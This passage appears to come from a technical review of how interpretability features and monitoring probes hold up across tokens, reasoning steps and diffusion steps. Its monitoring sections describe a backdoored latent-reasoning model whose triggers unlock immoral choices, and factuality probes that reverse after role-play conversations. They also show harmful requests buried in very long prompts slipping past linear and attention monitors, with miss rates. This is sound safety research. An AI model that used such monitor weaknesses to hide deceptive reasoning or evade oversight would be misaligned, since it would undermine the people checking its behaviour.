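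Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, trained SAEs on four such models, pooling activations from texts with different shares of masked tokens. They tracked the latents for topic, sentiment and style during generation. In MDLM (124 million parameters), the topic latents reached half of their total increase 2% of the way through the run, and the sentiment latents did so at 23%. In Dream (7 billion parameters), all the increase came in the last quarter of the run. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because Dream's training started from an ordinary language model.

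Zhou and colleagues used these curves to decide when to steer. They divided the run into blocks, computed each block's share $f_b$ of the total increase in a concept's latents, and steered each block in proportion to $f_b/\max f$. For topic in MDLM, 71% of the increase occurred in the first of eight blocks. If the other seven shared the rest equally, the steering in each would be about 6% of full strength. They report that this method balanced control and text quality better than steering equally throughout.

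The measure counts increases in each latent and ignores decreases. Suppose one latent for sports rises from 0 to 1 early, then falls back to 0 while a second sports latent rises to 1. The measure assigns half of the total increase to the late stage, although the concept was already present. A late increase can therefore mean either that the concept has just appeared or that it has moved to another latent.

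Masked and unmasked positions may need different dictionaries, because the model still has to predict the word at a masked position but already has it as input at an unmasked one. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained separate SAEs for the two cases in Dream and in LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model. The latents in one SAE are not matched to those in the other, so the dictionaries cannot be used to follow a feature as the model fills in a masked position.

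Wang and colleagues also measured how much the strongest latents at a position changed from step to step while Dream solved school mathematics problems. When Dream filled in words in a random order, the latents changed little, and it got 8% of the problems right. When it filled in the words it was most confident about first, it got 56% or 59% right, depending on how it measured confidence. In those runs, the latents at masked positions changed more at the beginning and then settled, and latents in deep layers continued to change after the model had fixed the word. More stable latents thus went with worse answers, perhaps because words filled in at random give the model little useful context for revising its other predictions.

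Small changes between neighbouring steps can also add up. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, a 2025 study of which units are active in LLaDA and other models, found that the overlap between consecutive steps stayed stable throughout the run, but fell rapidly between steps further apart. For example, if 98% of the active units carry over at each step and the others never return, only 36% of the original units are still active after 50 steps. The study measured the network's own units, so the choice of dictionary cannot explain the drift. A concept direction could still stay intact when the active units change, since a direction usually spans many units.

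Wang and colleagues steered the model by adding one latent's direction at all 30 denoising steps, and this moved the text towards that latent's concept. The direction must therefore work at some steps, but this experiment cannot show whether it works at all of them.

### What an SAE assumes about tokens

An ordinary language-model SAE already trains on tokens from every position in a text and uses the same encoder and decoder for all of them. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) argue that this builds in an unrealistic assumption about how concepts behave over time.

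Their argument treats the SAE's loss as a statement about probabilities. Minimising a reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty $R$ is equivalent to finding the most probable latents, if their probability before seeing the activations is

$$P(z_1,\dots,z_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} e^{-\lambda R(z_t)}.$$

The product has a separate factor for each token. Under this assumption, a latent for Harry Potter that is active on one token is no more likely than usual to be active on the next. The number of active latents also has the same distribution at the start of a text as 500 tokens later.

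Real activations behave differently. In two language models, Lubana and colleagues found that the intrinsic dimension of activations at each position, roughly the number of independent ways in which they vary, rose steadily along the text. This suggests that later tokens carry more concepts at once. In an artificial signal without this dependence on position, the intrinsic dimension stayed nearly constant. A combination of the previous 500 activations could also reproduce up to 80% of the variance of the current one, whereas 500 random directions in the same 2,304-dimensional space would explain only about 22%. Later tokens therefore seem to reuse directions from earlier ones, but a combination of 500 vectors can fit an activation well even if no single concept keeps its direction.

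An unrealistic assumption is not always harmful. The loss does not reward an SAE for keeping a latent active across tokens, but the SAE can still do so for a hundred tokens if the activations require it. A fixed limit on the number of active latents is more serious. Lubana and colleagues prove that if activations vary in at least as many dimensions as the SAE has active latents, and the SAE still reconstructs them well, then even very similar activations will sometimes activate different latents.

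For example, suppose the network represents the days of the week as points on a circle, and the SAE can use only one latent at a time. One latent can reproduce only points along a single ray from the centre. As the text moves from Monday to Tuesday, the network's representation moves smoothly along the circle, but the SAE has to switch one latent off and another on. If the number of dimensions grows along a text while the limit on active latents stays fixed, this should happen more often at later tokens. Someone who compared the active latents at token 5 and token 5,000 could then mistake the effect of the limit for a change in the network's concepts.

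### Separating slow features from fast ones

Lubana and colleagues propose a method that treats continuity as normal. Temporal Feature Analysis splits each activation into a part that the earlier tokens predict and a part that is new:

$$x_t = x_t^{\mathrm{pred}} + x_t^{\mathrm{new}}.$$

The predictable part of $x_t$ is its projection onto a direction that a learned attention mechanism computes from the earlier activations. The new part is sparse and perpendicular to that direction. The method assumes independence between tokens only for the new part.

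The predictable part divided stories into events, distinguished the user's turns from the assistant's, and correctly handled garden-path sentences, whose first words suggest the wrong grammatical structure. Standard SAEs had clear difficulty with these tasks.

ReSAE also subtracts what the past predicts, but it then gives each latent one strength for the whole trajectory, whereas Temporal Feature Analysis computes new strengths at every token. If a model starts to reason deceptively at token 200 and continues for a thousand tokens, the change should appear in the new part around token 200 and in the predictable part afterwards. A monitor that used only the new part could therefore miss most of the deceptive reasoning.

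In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues divide an SAE's latents into a high-level group and a low-level group. An extra loss makes the high-level latents similar on neighbouring tokens of the same text and different between texts. Without the requirement to differ between texts, these latents could meet the similarity requirement by never changing. A variant compares each token with a random earlier one instead of its neighbour, which encourages consistency over longer distances. The low-level latents have no such constraint and learn whatever the high-level ones leave unexplained. In a text about a trial, a high-level latent might represent the legal setting throughout, while low-level latents respond to individual words.

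As with the consistency term in TIDE, training rewards the high-level latents for being persistent, so their persistence alone is weak evidence about the network. It is still some evidence, because the SAE must also reconstruct the activations, and a latent that stayed active after its concept had gone would add to the error. Training the same SAE on neighbouring pairs from texts with shuffled sentences could help separate the two effects. If the latents were just as persistent there, the loss would be producing much of the persistence.

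## Monitors tested along a conversation or a chain of reasoning

Developers usually fit a monitor on short texts and then run it on conversations or reasoning that can be thousands of tokens long. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a fixed factuality probe works on these longer texts, mainly using the 27-billion-parameter chat version of Google's Gemma 3.

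### A factuality probe in a long conversation

Lampinen and colleagues fitted the probe, a logistic regression, on generic yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They gave the model each question once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", as if the model had already given that answer, and recorded the activation while it read the answer. The true answer is "yes" about as often as "no", so the probe cannot succeed by recognising either word.

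They summarise the results with a margin. If $\phi(q,a)$ is the probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, and $a^+$ and $a^-$ are the true and false answers, then

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i,a_i^+) - \phi(q_i,a_i^-)\right].$$

A question whose true answer scores 3 and whose false answer scores $-2$ adds 5 to the margin. If a long conversation lowered both scores by 4, the question would still add 5. The margin therefore does not change under any shift that a new threshold could correct. A negative margin means false answers now score higher on average than true ones.

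The first test was a short prompt in which the user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. This prompt alone greatly reduced the margin, and adding two example exchanges made it negative. A probe for ethics reversed in the same way. Gemma's accuracy on general factual questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, so the probe may have been tracking the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one.

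Lampinen and colleagues therefore refitted the probe on a mixture of ordinary and opposite-day prompts, and always used the truth as the label. They then replayed two conversations to Gemma as though it had written the replies. One, from earlier published research, is about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god.

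| Questions | Gemma's accuracy with no conversation | Gemma's accuracy after the conversation | Probe's margin after the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% (both conversations) | Roughly unchanged |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | Negative |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% | Negative |

The probe still classifies the general questions correctly, even though they follow just as much text as the questions on the conversation's topic, so the reversal must come from what the conversation says rather than its length. However, Lampinen and colleagues chose the probe's layer partly by its performance on general questions in these same conversations, which makes the probe look more stable on those questions.

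Choosing another layer would not have prevented the reversal. Factuality became reliably decodable around layers 24 to 26, and the pattern was similar in later layers. The reversal also occurred when Gemma wrote its own replies to nearly the same user messages. It was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. Qwen3 14B gave similar but noisier opposite-day results. The researchers could not run the consciousness test on Qwen3 14B because it answered those questions at chance even without a conversation.

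They also tried contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction that gives consistent answers to yes/no questions without truth labels. It was less reliable than the supervised probe, and after a long conversation it often did worse than chance even on general questions.

The study covers only a few conversations, and the "factual" answers to some questions about consciousness are disputable. The chakra questions are less ambiguous, and the reversal was just as clear for them.

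### Did the direction change its meaning?

The direction may have stopped representing factuality. Or the model may treat different claims as true when it plays a role, and the direction may still mark whichever claims the model treats as true.

If the direction had changed its meaning altogether, the general questions should have reversed too. Other experiments also favour the role explanation. In a scripted argument between two copies of a language model about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth with the speaker. When the researchers added a final exchange to the chakra conversation, in which the user reveals that the conversation was an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies, the margin moved a long way back, though not above zero. Changes this quick are easier to explain by a role than by a lasting change in what the model knows.

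Stories had much less effect. The margin hardly changed after Gemma appeared to have written a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. A story about a conscious language model with Gemma's name changed it somewhat more, but still far less than the conversations did. For a large effect, the model evidently has to appear to have made the strange claims itself rather than just read about them.

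The direction could still have changed its meaning for one topic only. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes a hypothesis that models represent truth along many directions, some general and some specific to a domain. A conversation about chakras might alter only the domain-specific directions. Fitting a new probe to labelled claims about the topic after the conversation could help settle this. If the probe separated true from false held-out claims, the model would still be representing truth along another direction. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) contrasts "era-believed" with "era-false" claims to distinguish a model that is playing a role from one that has adopted it.

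Under either explanation, the probe fails as a lie detector because it scores the model's false claims about chakras as true. Training on opposite-day prompts did not help. The original probe, fitted without them, gave similar results in both conversations.

Steering results complicate the role explanation. The main probe is applied after the model has answered, so Lampinen and colleagues fitted another at the token just before the answer, to predict whether the true answer is yes. Adding this second probe's direction made the model more likely to say "yes" with no conversation and after the consciousness conversation, but more likely to say "no" after the full chakra conversation.

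If the direction simply marked what the model currently treats as true, pushing along it should favour "yes" in any role. Its meaning may have changed at this token. Alternatively, it may represent whether a claim is really true, since the researchers fitted it partly on opposite-day prompts, where the right response to a true claim is "no". Gemma answered every question in the chakra conversation wrongly, so a signal that a claim is true might have led it to answer "no". The direction would then have kept its meaning while later layers used it differently. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and it does not directly test the main probe because it uses a different token.

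### Latent reasoning tokens

Continuous-thought models reason in vectors that don't correspond to words, so a monitor has no text to read. Ramjee (2026), in *Ulterior Motives*, trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 of this kind on 10,000 everyday moral dilemmas with two triggers. The model was trained to reason immorally but still choose the moral action when the arming trigger is present. The release trigger has no effect alone, but with both triggers the model chooses the immoral action. In tests, the model acted morally in 94.2% of cases with no trigger, 91.7% with the arming trigger, 93.8% with the release trigger and 12.4% with both.

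The model reasoned for six latent tokens, and Ramjee fitted a separate linear probe at each one to distinguish runs with both triggers from runs with only the release trigger. Ramjee then tested whether the probes could distinguish armed runs from runs with no trigger, which nearly always end in the same kind of action.

| | First latent token | Sixth latent token |
|---|---|---|
| Armed runs detected, out of 1,000 | 887 | 563 |
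| Untriggered runs correctly passed, out of 1,000 | 906 | 917 |
| Accuracy calculated from these counts | 89.7% | 74.0% |
| Accuracy in the paper's main results | 89.4% | 58.3% |

The two accuracies for the sixth token conflict, and the paper does not explain why. Both show a decline, but its size is uncertain.

These results show the signal fading across tokens. They do not show that a probe fails when moved from one token to another, because every position had its own probe. By the sixth token, armed runs look more like normal ones, while the probes' results on normal runs hardly change. Whole activations follow the same pattern, with the cosine similarity between armed and untriggered runs rising from 0.9952 to 0.9991 and the similarity between armed runs and runs with both triggers falling from 0.9987 to 0.9948.

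The signal may fade only along the direction that the probes learned. The sixth probe still reached 88.7% on the distinction it was trained to make, compared with 97.2% for the first. In the training data, only one of the two groups is about to choose an immoral action. A late probe could rely on that upcoming action, which armed runs lack, and miss immoral reasoning that is still present along another direction.

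A more basic problem is that the arming trigger appears in the positive examples in both training and testing. The probes could be detecting a trace of that token, which fades as the model moves on, rather than immoral reasoning. Ramjee's design rules out this shortcut only for the release trigger. A control could use a second trigger that has no effect on the model's reasoning.

The value of monitoring latent tokens also depends on whether they affect the answer. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, swapped latent tokens between questions in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In Llama 3 8B, this changed 17.9% of answers and left accuracy at about 61%. Swapping written reasoning changed 52.8% of answers and lowered accuracy from 62.8% to 43.4%. If latent tokens affect the answer this little, a monitor could read them perfectly and still miss whatever determines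 it. They seem to matter more in Ramjee's model, where runs with both triggers ended in a moral action 43.7% of the time with two latent tokens and 12.4% with six.

A concept can also stay readable after the model has stopped using it. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) trained a three-layer model on short arithmetic chains with a known intermediate result. Probes could read this result at all six latent tokens. To find out where the model used it, they corrupted one of the inputs, then restored the activation from a correct run at a single position. This recovered about 80% of the lost accuracy at the first latent token and 70% at the second, but nothing at later ones. In another test, they let the answer attend to only one latent token at a time, and any of the first four recovered most of the accuracy. The exact range differs between the two tests, but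 both indicate that the model uses the result at the early latent tokens.

### Probes on written reasoning

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict which of four options a reasoning model would eventually choose. They studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). Linear probes that read one token at a time performed near chance across layers and positions. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token when combining them, did much better. They trained it on randomly chosen beginnings of reasoning chains, so the same probe had to work at any length.

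On MMLU-Redux, a test that mostly requires recall, the attention probe could often predict the final choice from the beginning of the chain, while a language model that read only the text needed to see much more of the chain. On one question about the term "New World Order", the probe was over 90% confident from the first step, yet DeepSeek-R1 went through all four options three times. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe's accuracy rose more gradually as the written reasoning progressed. Cutting the chain short and asking the model for its answer showed a similar difference between the two tests.

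The probe's success at every length is limited evidence that the feature lasts. If the model represents its choice at token 200, the attention probe can still detect it there when the chain has reached token 5,000, even if no later token represents it. Boppana and colleagues suggest that the model updates its answer at particular tokens, which would explain why single-token probes fail. But a linear probe that uses one direction for all positions would also fail if every token represented the answer along a different direction.

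When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the attention probe's confidence reached 95%, the model kept 97% of its MMLU accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens. The probe was trained on MMLU but also worked on GPQA, and further training on 20 questions made almost no difference.

Single-token probes can work for simpler targets. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) fitted one probe per layer to the last token of each reasoning step, pooling all the steps. Depending on the task, the probe predicted how many brackets were open, whether the final conclusion was true, or which arithmetic operation the step used. Accuracy was 71% to 92% in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One direction therefore works reasonably well on average across steps, but it could still perform poorly at late ones.

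Ye and colleagues also corrupted one step at a time, deleted everything after it, and measured how much confidence the model lost in the correct answer. They report that the loss peaks 70% to 85% of the way through the chain and that later steps contribute little, while the model's internal representations remain stable. But on the logic task, the peak fell outside this range in two of the three models. It came at the last of 16 steps, so there were no later steps to test. Gemma-2-9B gives a clearer example of a model failing to use information on the bracket task, where a probe could read the number of open brackets with 82% accuracy although the model got every answer wrong.

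*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) found that linear probes could also identify the step number from a model's activations. They identified early steps almost perfectly even in shallow layers, but later steps only in deeper layers. This step information could make a monitor's scores drift from step to step, like the shift in the earlier two-class example. A separate threshold for each step could correct the drift.

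Early positions are sometimes better for predicting what a model will do later. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studies models that recognise a test without saying so, and uses probes to predict whether they will produce a particular marker. The best position varied with the kind of text. Overall, it was just before the reasoning began, where the best probe had a median AUROC of only 0.661 over four benchmarks. Further into the reasoning, scores fell to near chance on two benchmarks, but on another some probes reached about 0.70 near the end.

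A direct test of transfer would fit a probe at each reasoning step and score it, unchanged, at all the others. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) does this across prompting conditions instead of reasoning steps. It uses models fine-tuned to hide one of five concepts, and one of the conditions lets the model think before it answers. The probes transferred well across many of the conditions. This is encouraging, but the test does not compare token positions, and fine-tuning may have made the hidden concepts unusually easy to find. Boppana and colleagues trained on random beginnings and Ye and colleagues on pooled steps. Both approaches mix positions in training, so neither study isolates transfer from one position to another.

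### Monitors on very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues provide the clearest figures on how length affects a monitor. They trained probes on prompts of up to about 10,000 tokens and tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000. To build the long prompts, they surrounded a request with code, placing harmful requests at the beginning, at the end or before the last block. They set the thresholds on short prompts only.

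| Probe | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention within 10-token windows, highest window counts | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention in training, highest-scoring tokens count in use | 0.0% | 44.0% |

On short attacks, the linear and attention probes had missed only 13.7% and 10.0%.

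Dilution explains most of this. In the earlier example, 50 tokens of an attack scored $+4$ and the rest scored $-1$. Among 900,000 tokens, the attack raises the average score by only about 0.0003. Harmless prompts probably differ from one another by far more than that, so a new threshold would not help much.

An attention probe has the same problem because its weights must add up to one. If it gives each of 50 attack tokens $e^5 \approx 148$ times the weight of an ordinary token, the attack gets 89% of the total weight when there are 950 ordinary tokens, but only 0.8% when there are 900,000. This drop occurs even if the model represents the attack the same way in both cases.

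Taking the highest score prevents dilution, but it lets any harmless token trigger a false alarm. If tokens were independent, a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts with 1,000 tokens would flag $1 - 0.99^{900} \approx 99.99\%$ of harmless prompts with 900,000 tokens. Tokens are not independent, and the last probe in the table flagged 44%. Averaging over short windows before taking the highest score smooths out isolated spikes, which is probably why the windowed probe flagged so few harmless prompts while catching most attacks.

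Dilution can also happen inside the language model. *LongGuard* (2026) studied six guardrails, which are language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. As the surrounding harmless text grew from 250 to 32,000 tokens, attention from the last token, which gives the verdict, to the unsafe passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1. A monitor that reads only this token could miss the passage however well it combines scores. In models where each token attends only to earlier ones, text before the passage can change the passage's activations but text after it cannot, so a monitor that scores every token can still find the passage when harmless text is added after it.

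Kramár and colleagues also tested exchanges that start innocently and become malicious over several turns. The attention probe missed 35.9% of these attacks and the windowed probe missed 26.3%, even though the training data included conversations of this kind.

### Training on more positions and combining tokens

Adding long prompts to the training data reduced the attention probe's miss rate from 87.9% to 1.3%. Training then took 22 times the computing resources, partly because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory. The windowed probe did nearly as well on long prompts after training only on short ones. Cutting reasoning chains at random points, as Boppana and colleagues did, takes fewer resources because one chain provides many training examples of different lengths.

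We can expect varied training data to help only with the kinds of variation it contains. Lampinen and colleagues trained the probe on opposite-day examples, which cover one way answers can depart from the truth, but it still failed when the model took on a role. More examples from late positions would probably not have helped either, since length alone did not make the probe fail.

The best way to combine tokens depends on where the signal is. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) detects false statements in long answers. With answers of up to 1,024 tokens, using the highest-scoring token gave an AUROC 6.8 to 21.8 percentage points higher than a probe at a fixed position. Its advantage over a plain average grew from 8.1 points at 256 tokens to 12.1 at 1,024 in one model, but was only about one point in another. In Ramjee's results, the first latent token alone gave 89.4% accuracy, while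 a probe on the average of all six gave 68.7%, because the later tokens diluted the early signal.

Learned token weights are not always better than a plain average. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes each activation by its angles to a fixed set of reference activations, so that a monitor can work on different models. With this representation, a balanced attention probe nearly matched a plain average on short responses but did much worse on longer ones, even within the same model. This problem did not occur with ordinary activations. One explanation in the paper is that an attention probe has to learn both which tokens matter and how to classify them, which is difficult when harmful examples are rare.

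### Reading changes across layers

A different remedy is to ignore the activations themselves and read how they change from layer to layer. Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, compute the difference between successive layers for every token,

$$d_{t,\ell} = h_{t,\ell+1} - h_{t,\ell},$$

and feed the differences into an LSTM, a small neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time. It judges whether a proposed answer to a question is correct.

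Taking differences between consecutive layers could in principle make a monitor less sensitive to position. If a long context adds a vector to the residual stream in an early layer and the later layers leave it there, the vector cancels out of the later differences. But the differences still contain nearly everything the activations do. Adding them up gives $h_{t,L} - h_{t,0}$, the final activation minus the starting one, so an LSTM could learn to reconstruct much of what the method is supposed to remove.

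Damirchi and colleagues trained the LSTM on one question-answering benchmark at a time and tested it on eight others. With Llama 3.1 8B, its average accuracy was higher than a linear probe's for all eight training sets. When they trained on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, it scored 79.3% on the other benchmarks, compared with 70.5% for the linear probe. On CommonsenseQA the gain was less than one point.

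Much of the advantage seems to come from using more of the network. The linear probe reads one token at one layer, whereas the LSTM reads every token at every layer. An LSTM trained on the raw activations is a fairer comparison:

| Training set | Linear probe | LSTM on raw activations | LSTM on differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 70.5% | 83.6% | 79.3% |
| ARC-Easy | 71.0% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
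| OpenBookQA | 65.1% | 69.9% | 76.8% |

These are average accuracies on benchmarks that the classifier did not see in training. Differences helped only on OpenBookQA. Damirchi and colleagues suggest this is because its questions come with a fact that the classifier can too easily rely on when it uses raw activations. In a separate test on toxic language, differences transferred to new data better than raw activations in three of four models, by 0.4 to 2.2 points.

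The LSTM trained on ARC-Challenge transferred surprisingly well to BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. It reached 96.9%, while the LSTM trained on BoolQ itself reached 85.1%. This may be because correct and incorrect answers in the test data differ in some way that has little to do with truth.

The experiments do not test transfer between token positions. They use questions with ready-made answers, and Damirchi and colleagues leave model-generated reasoning for future work. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so a 5,000-token chain would give the LSTM about 160,000 vectors to read in sequence. The LSTM would also have to generalize from short training texts to long ones, which the averaging probes failed to do.

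## Interventions at different stages

Monitors only read activations, so researchers have to change a feature at two stages and compare the results to test whether it has the same effect at both. Tinaz and colleagues did this for image generation by editing pictures near the beginning, middle and end of a run of Stable Diffusion 1.4.

### Editing images early, midway and late

They trained separate SAEs, each with 5,120 latents, on activations from the first, middle and last of 50 denoising steps. To label the latents, they generated images for 40,000 prompts and used existing vision models to outline the objects in them. They gave a latent an object's name if the area where it was active matched the object's outline, using a cutoff of 0.5 for intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover.

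The labelled latents can predict where each object will appear in the finished picture. At the first step, latents from the network's middle block did this with an average IoU of about 0.26, although the model's own estimate of the image showed nothing recognisable yet. That score is hard to interpret alone, because if an object fills a quarter of the picture, a prediction that covers the whole picture scores 0.25. Accuracy rose from the first step to the middle step and then levelled off, partly because the vision models' outlines were imperfect.

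The editing experiments are better evidence that early latents influence the layout. To move an object, Tinaz and colleagues added the directions of its latents in one quadrant of the image and subtracted them everywhere else. To change the style, they added one latent's direction across the whole image. They applied each edit to the middle block throughout one phase of the run.

| | Early phase | Middle phase | Final phase |
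|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the run | First 40% | Next 40% | Last 20% |
| Object in the chosen quadrant (chance is 25%) | 80% | 35% | 23% |
| Image closer to the chosen style | 69% | 93% | 78% |
| Average gain in similarity to the style | 0.007 | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Overall visual change (LPIPS) | 0.653 | 0.385 | 0.114 |

The first success rate covers ten objects, such as dogs, books and cars. The second covers 1,000 prompts and three concepts: cartoons, paintings, and scenes of sea and sand. Similarity comes from CLIP, a model that scores how well images and words match, and an edit with a random effect would raise it about half the time. (The paper's running text swaps the early and final style rates, and the table here follows the paper's own table.)

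In the early phase, style edits rearranged the picture without applying the intended style. In the middle phase, they changed the style and kept the layout. Attempts to move objects in this phase failed. For example, an edit meant to put a book in the top-left corner turned a teacup there into a book and left the original large book where it was. In the final phase, both kinds of edit changed only fine texture.

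The phases differed in edit strength and number of steps. The object edits used a strength setting of 4,000 in the early phase, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end, so weaker edits could explain part of the difference in results. But the middle edits already distorted the images at 400, so more strength would probably not have helped. The final phase had half as many steps as either of the others.

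### Why a late edit might fail

At least three explanations are possible. The network may represent the concept along a new direction by that stage, the researchers may have chosen the wrong latent from the late-stage dictionary, or the rest of the computation may no longer depend on the concept.

Tinaz and colleagues may well have chosen the wrong latents for style. They picked the style latents from the middle dictionary by looking at images. In each of the other two dictionaries, they took the latent whose labels had an average word embedding closest to that of the middle dictionary's latent. Those labels are names of objects, which describe a style poorly. The labels were also least distinct at the first step, where the average cosine between the label embeddings of different latents was 0.433, compared with 0.344 at the last step. The early style edits may therefore have used latents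 that represent something other than style.

The cartoon latent has the same number, 1722, in all three dictionaries. This is unlikely to happen by chance among 5,120 latents, so perhaps the three SAEs started training from the same random weights. If so, comparing latents with the same number would be an easy way to measure how much a concept's direction changes between steps.

A wrong match is less likely for objects, because the labels record object names and the late latents outlined the objects accurately. A change in the concept's direction between phases is also a poor explanation. Each phase used latents fitted to its own activations, so the late edits should already have followed any such change. The latents that best detect an object may still not be the ones that control its position.

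That leaves the rest of the computation, and simple arithmetic shows why it matters. At each step, the predicted noise $\epsilon$ implies an estimate of the clean image:

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

If an edit changes the network's output $\epsilon$ by $\delta$, the estimated image changes by $\sqrt{(1-\bar\alpha_t)/\bar\alpha_t}$ times $\delta$. This factor is about 10 near the start of generation, where $\bar\alpha_t = 0.01$, and about 0.1 near the end, where $\bar\alpha_t = 0.99$. The same change therefore has about a hundredth of the effect near the end, so a late edit can fail even if the network represents and responds to the concept exactly as it did earlier.

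The style results fit this explanation. Dividing the gain in similarity by the overall visual change gives about 0.053 for the final phase and 0.055 for the middle phase, but only 0.011 for the early one. The comparison is rough because neither scale is linear, but it suggests that the late edits changed the image in the intended way but too weakly, whereas the early edits changed it a lot in unintended ways.

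The U-Net's architecture may also weaken edits. Its skip connections carry information around the middle block, and Tinaz and colleagues suggest this is why their early edits had to be so strong. Late in the run, these connections would carry a nearly finished image past the edit. But Mazur and colleagues used a transformer without this bypass, and their late edits to the text stream also failed to remove a cat.

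Recording the network's output immediately after an edit would help explain why the edit fails to change the final picture. If the output barely changes, the network either does not use the edited feature or compensates through other pathways. If the output changes as intended but the final picture does not, the edit came too late in sampling or later steps reversed it.

### Reusing one dictionary at every step

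*One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) used the same dictionary throughout, so it did not need to match latents. Surkov and colleagues trained SAEs on SDXL Turbo's one-step process. Each SAE covered one of four attention blocks, had 5,120 latents and was trained on 1.5 million prompts. They then applied the SAEs without retraining to Turbo's four-step process and to the original SDXL model, which has different weights and took 20 steps.

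They plotted the explained variance at each step for 100 images and described it as high throughout. They also measured the cosine similarity between the latents' strengths at consecutive steps. The active latents changed quickly at first, then overlapped strongly for most of the run. As with ReSAE's and LLaDA's activations, such averages could hide a single concept that moved, or small changes that add up over the run.

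A dictionary learned from one-step generation also works in twenty-step generation, possibly because a model that generates an image in one pass has to settle everything from layout to texture in that pass. Its activations may therefore already include the concepts that a slower model uses at different times. Surkov and colleagues found some support for this in Turbo, where one block mainly affects composition, a later one adds details, and the last of the four determines colour and texture. This order resembles the one that other researchers have seen across denoising steps.

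The dictionary also works for editing. Surkov and colleagues generated pairs of images from the same noise with slightly different prompts, such as a pig and a bunny with big eyes. They then added the most distinctive latents from one image while generating the other in four steps. In eight of nine categories of edit, adding SAE latents brought the image closer to the new prompt than transferring individual neurons or whole activations did, for the same amount of visual change. The exception was deleting objects, where the object often moved elsewhere instead. They selected the latents by averaging their strengths over the steps, so the test shows that fixed directions work over the whole process, but it doesn't show at which steps they work.

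Another experiment added a latent for tiger texture to a pirate's face and to a cat during different parts of a 25-step SDXL run. Some edits lasted five steps, and others began at various points and continued to the end. Edits that started later preserved more of the original picture. Latents from the colour-and-texture block began to work later in the run than those from the composition block.

In the SharedSAE erasure experiment, the researchers chose new latents for each block. Here only the timing changes, while the latent and its direction stay the same, so a wrong match between dictionaries cannot explain the differences. The evidence consists of example images, but it agrees with Tinaz and colleagues' finding that an edit's effect depends on when it is made, even if the dictionary describes the activations well at every step.

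An edit can also fail because of the way the sampler uses the prompt. SDXL and Stable Diffusion normally run the network twice at each step, once with the prompt ($\epsilon_c$) and once without it ($\epsilon_\varnothing$), and exaggerate the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\varnothing + \omega(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing).$$

Suppose an edit changes the output of a pass by $\delta$. Editing both passes changes the result by $\delta$, and editing only the pass with the prompt changes it by $\omega\delta$. Adding the direction in the pass with the prompt and subtracting it in the other changes the result by $(2\omega - 1)\delta$. With $\omega = 7.5$, the value Tinaz and colleagues used, the ratio of the three effects is $1 : 7.5 : 14$. Surkov and colleagues saw the same ordering when they added a tiger texture. The texture was invisible when they edited both passes, even at double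 strength, and appeared when they edited only the pass with the prompt. Adding in one pass and subtracting in the other worked best.

### Edit directions in the U-Net's bottleneck

The idea that one direction can serve at many timesteps is older than these dictionaries. Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, trained small changes to the activations in the U-Net's middle block, or bottleneck, that would add a smile to a face or turn a church into a factory. They wrote each sampling step as

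$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,P_t + D_t,$$

where $P_t$ is the estimated clean image and $D_t$ restores part of the noise. Changing the predicted noise alters both terms, and Kwon and colleagues showed that the two alterations nearly cancel. They therefore used the edited activations to compute $P_t$ and the original ones to compute $D_t$. The cancellation can't be complete, since Tinaz and colleagues and Surkov and colleagues changed both terms and still altered their images. It may be another reason why such edits have to be strong.

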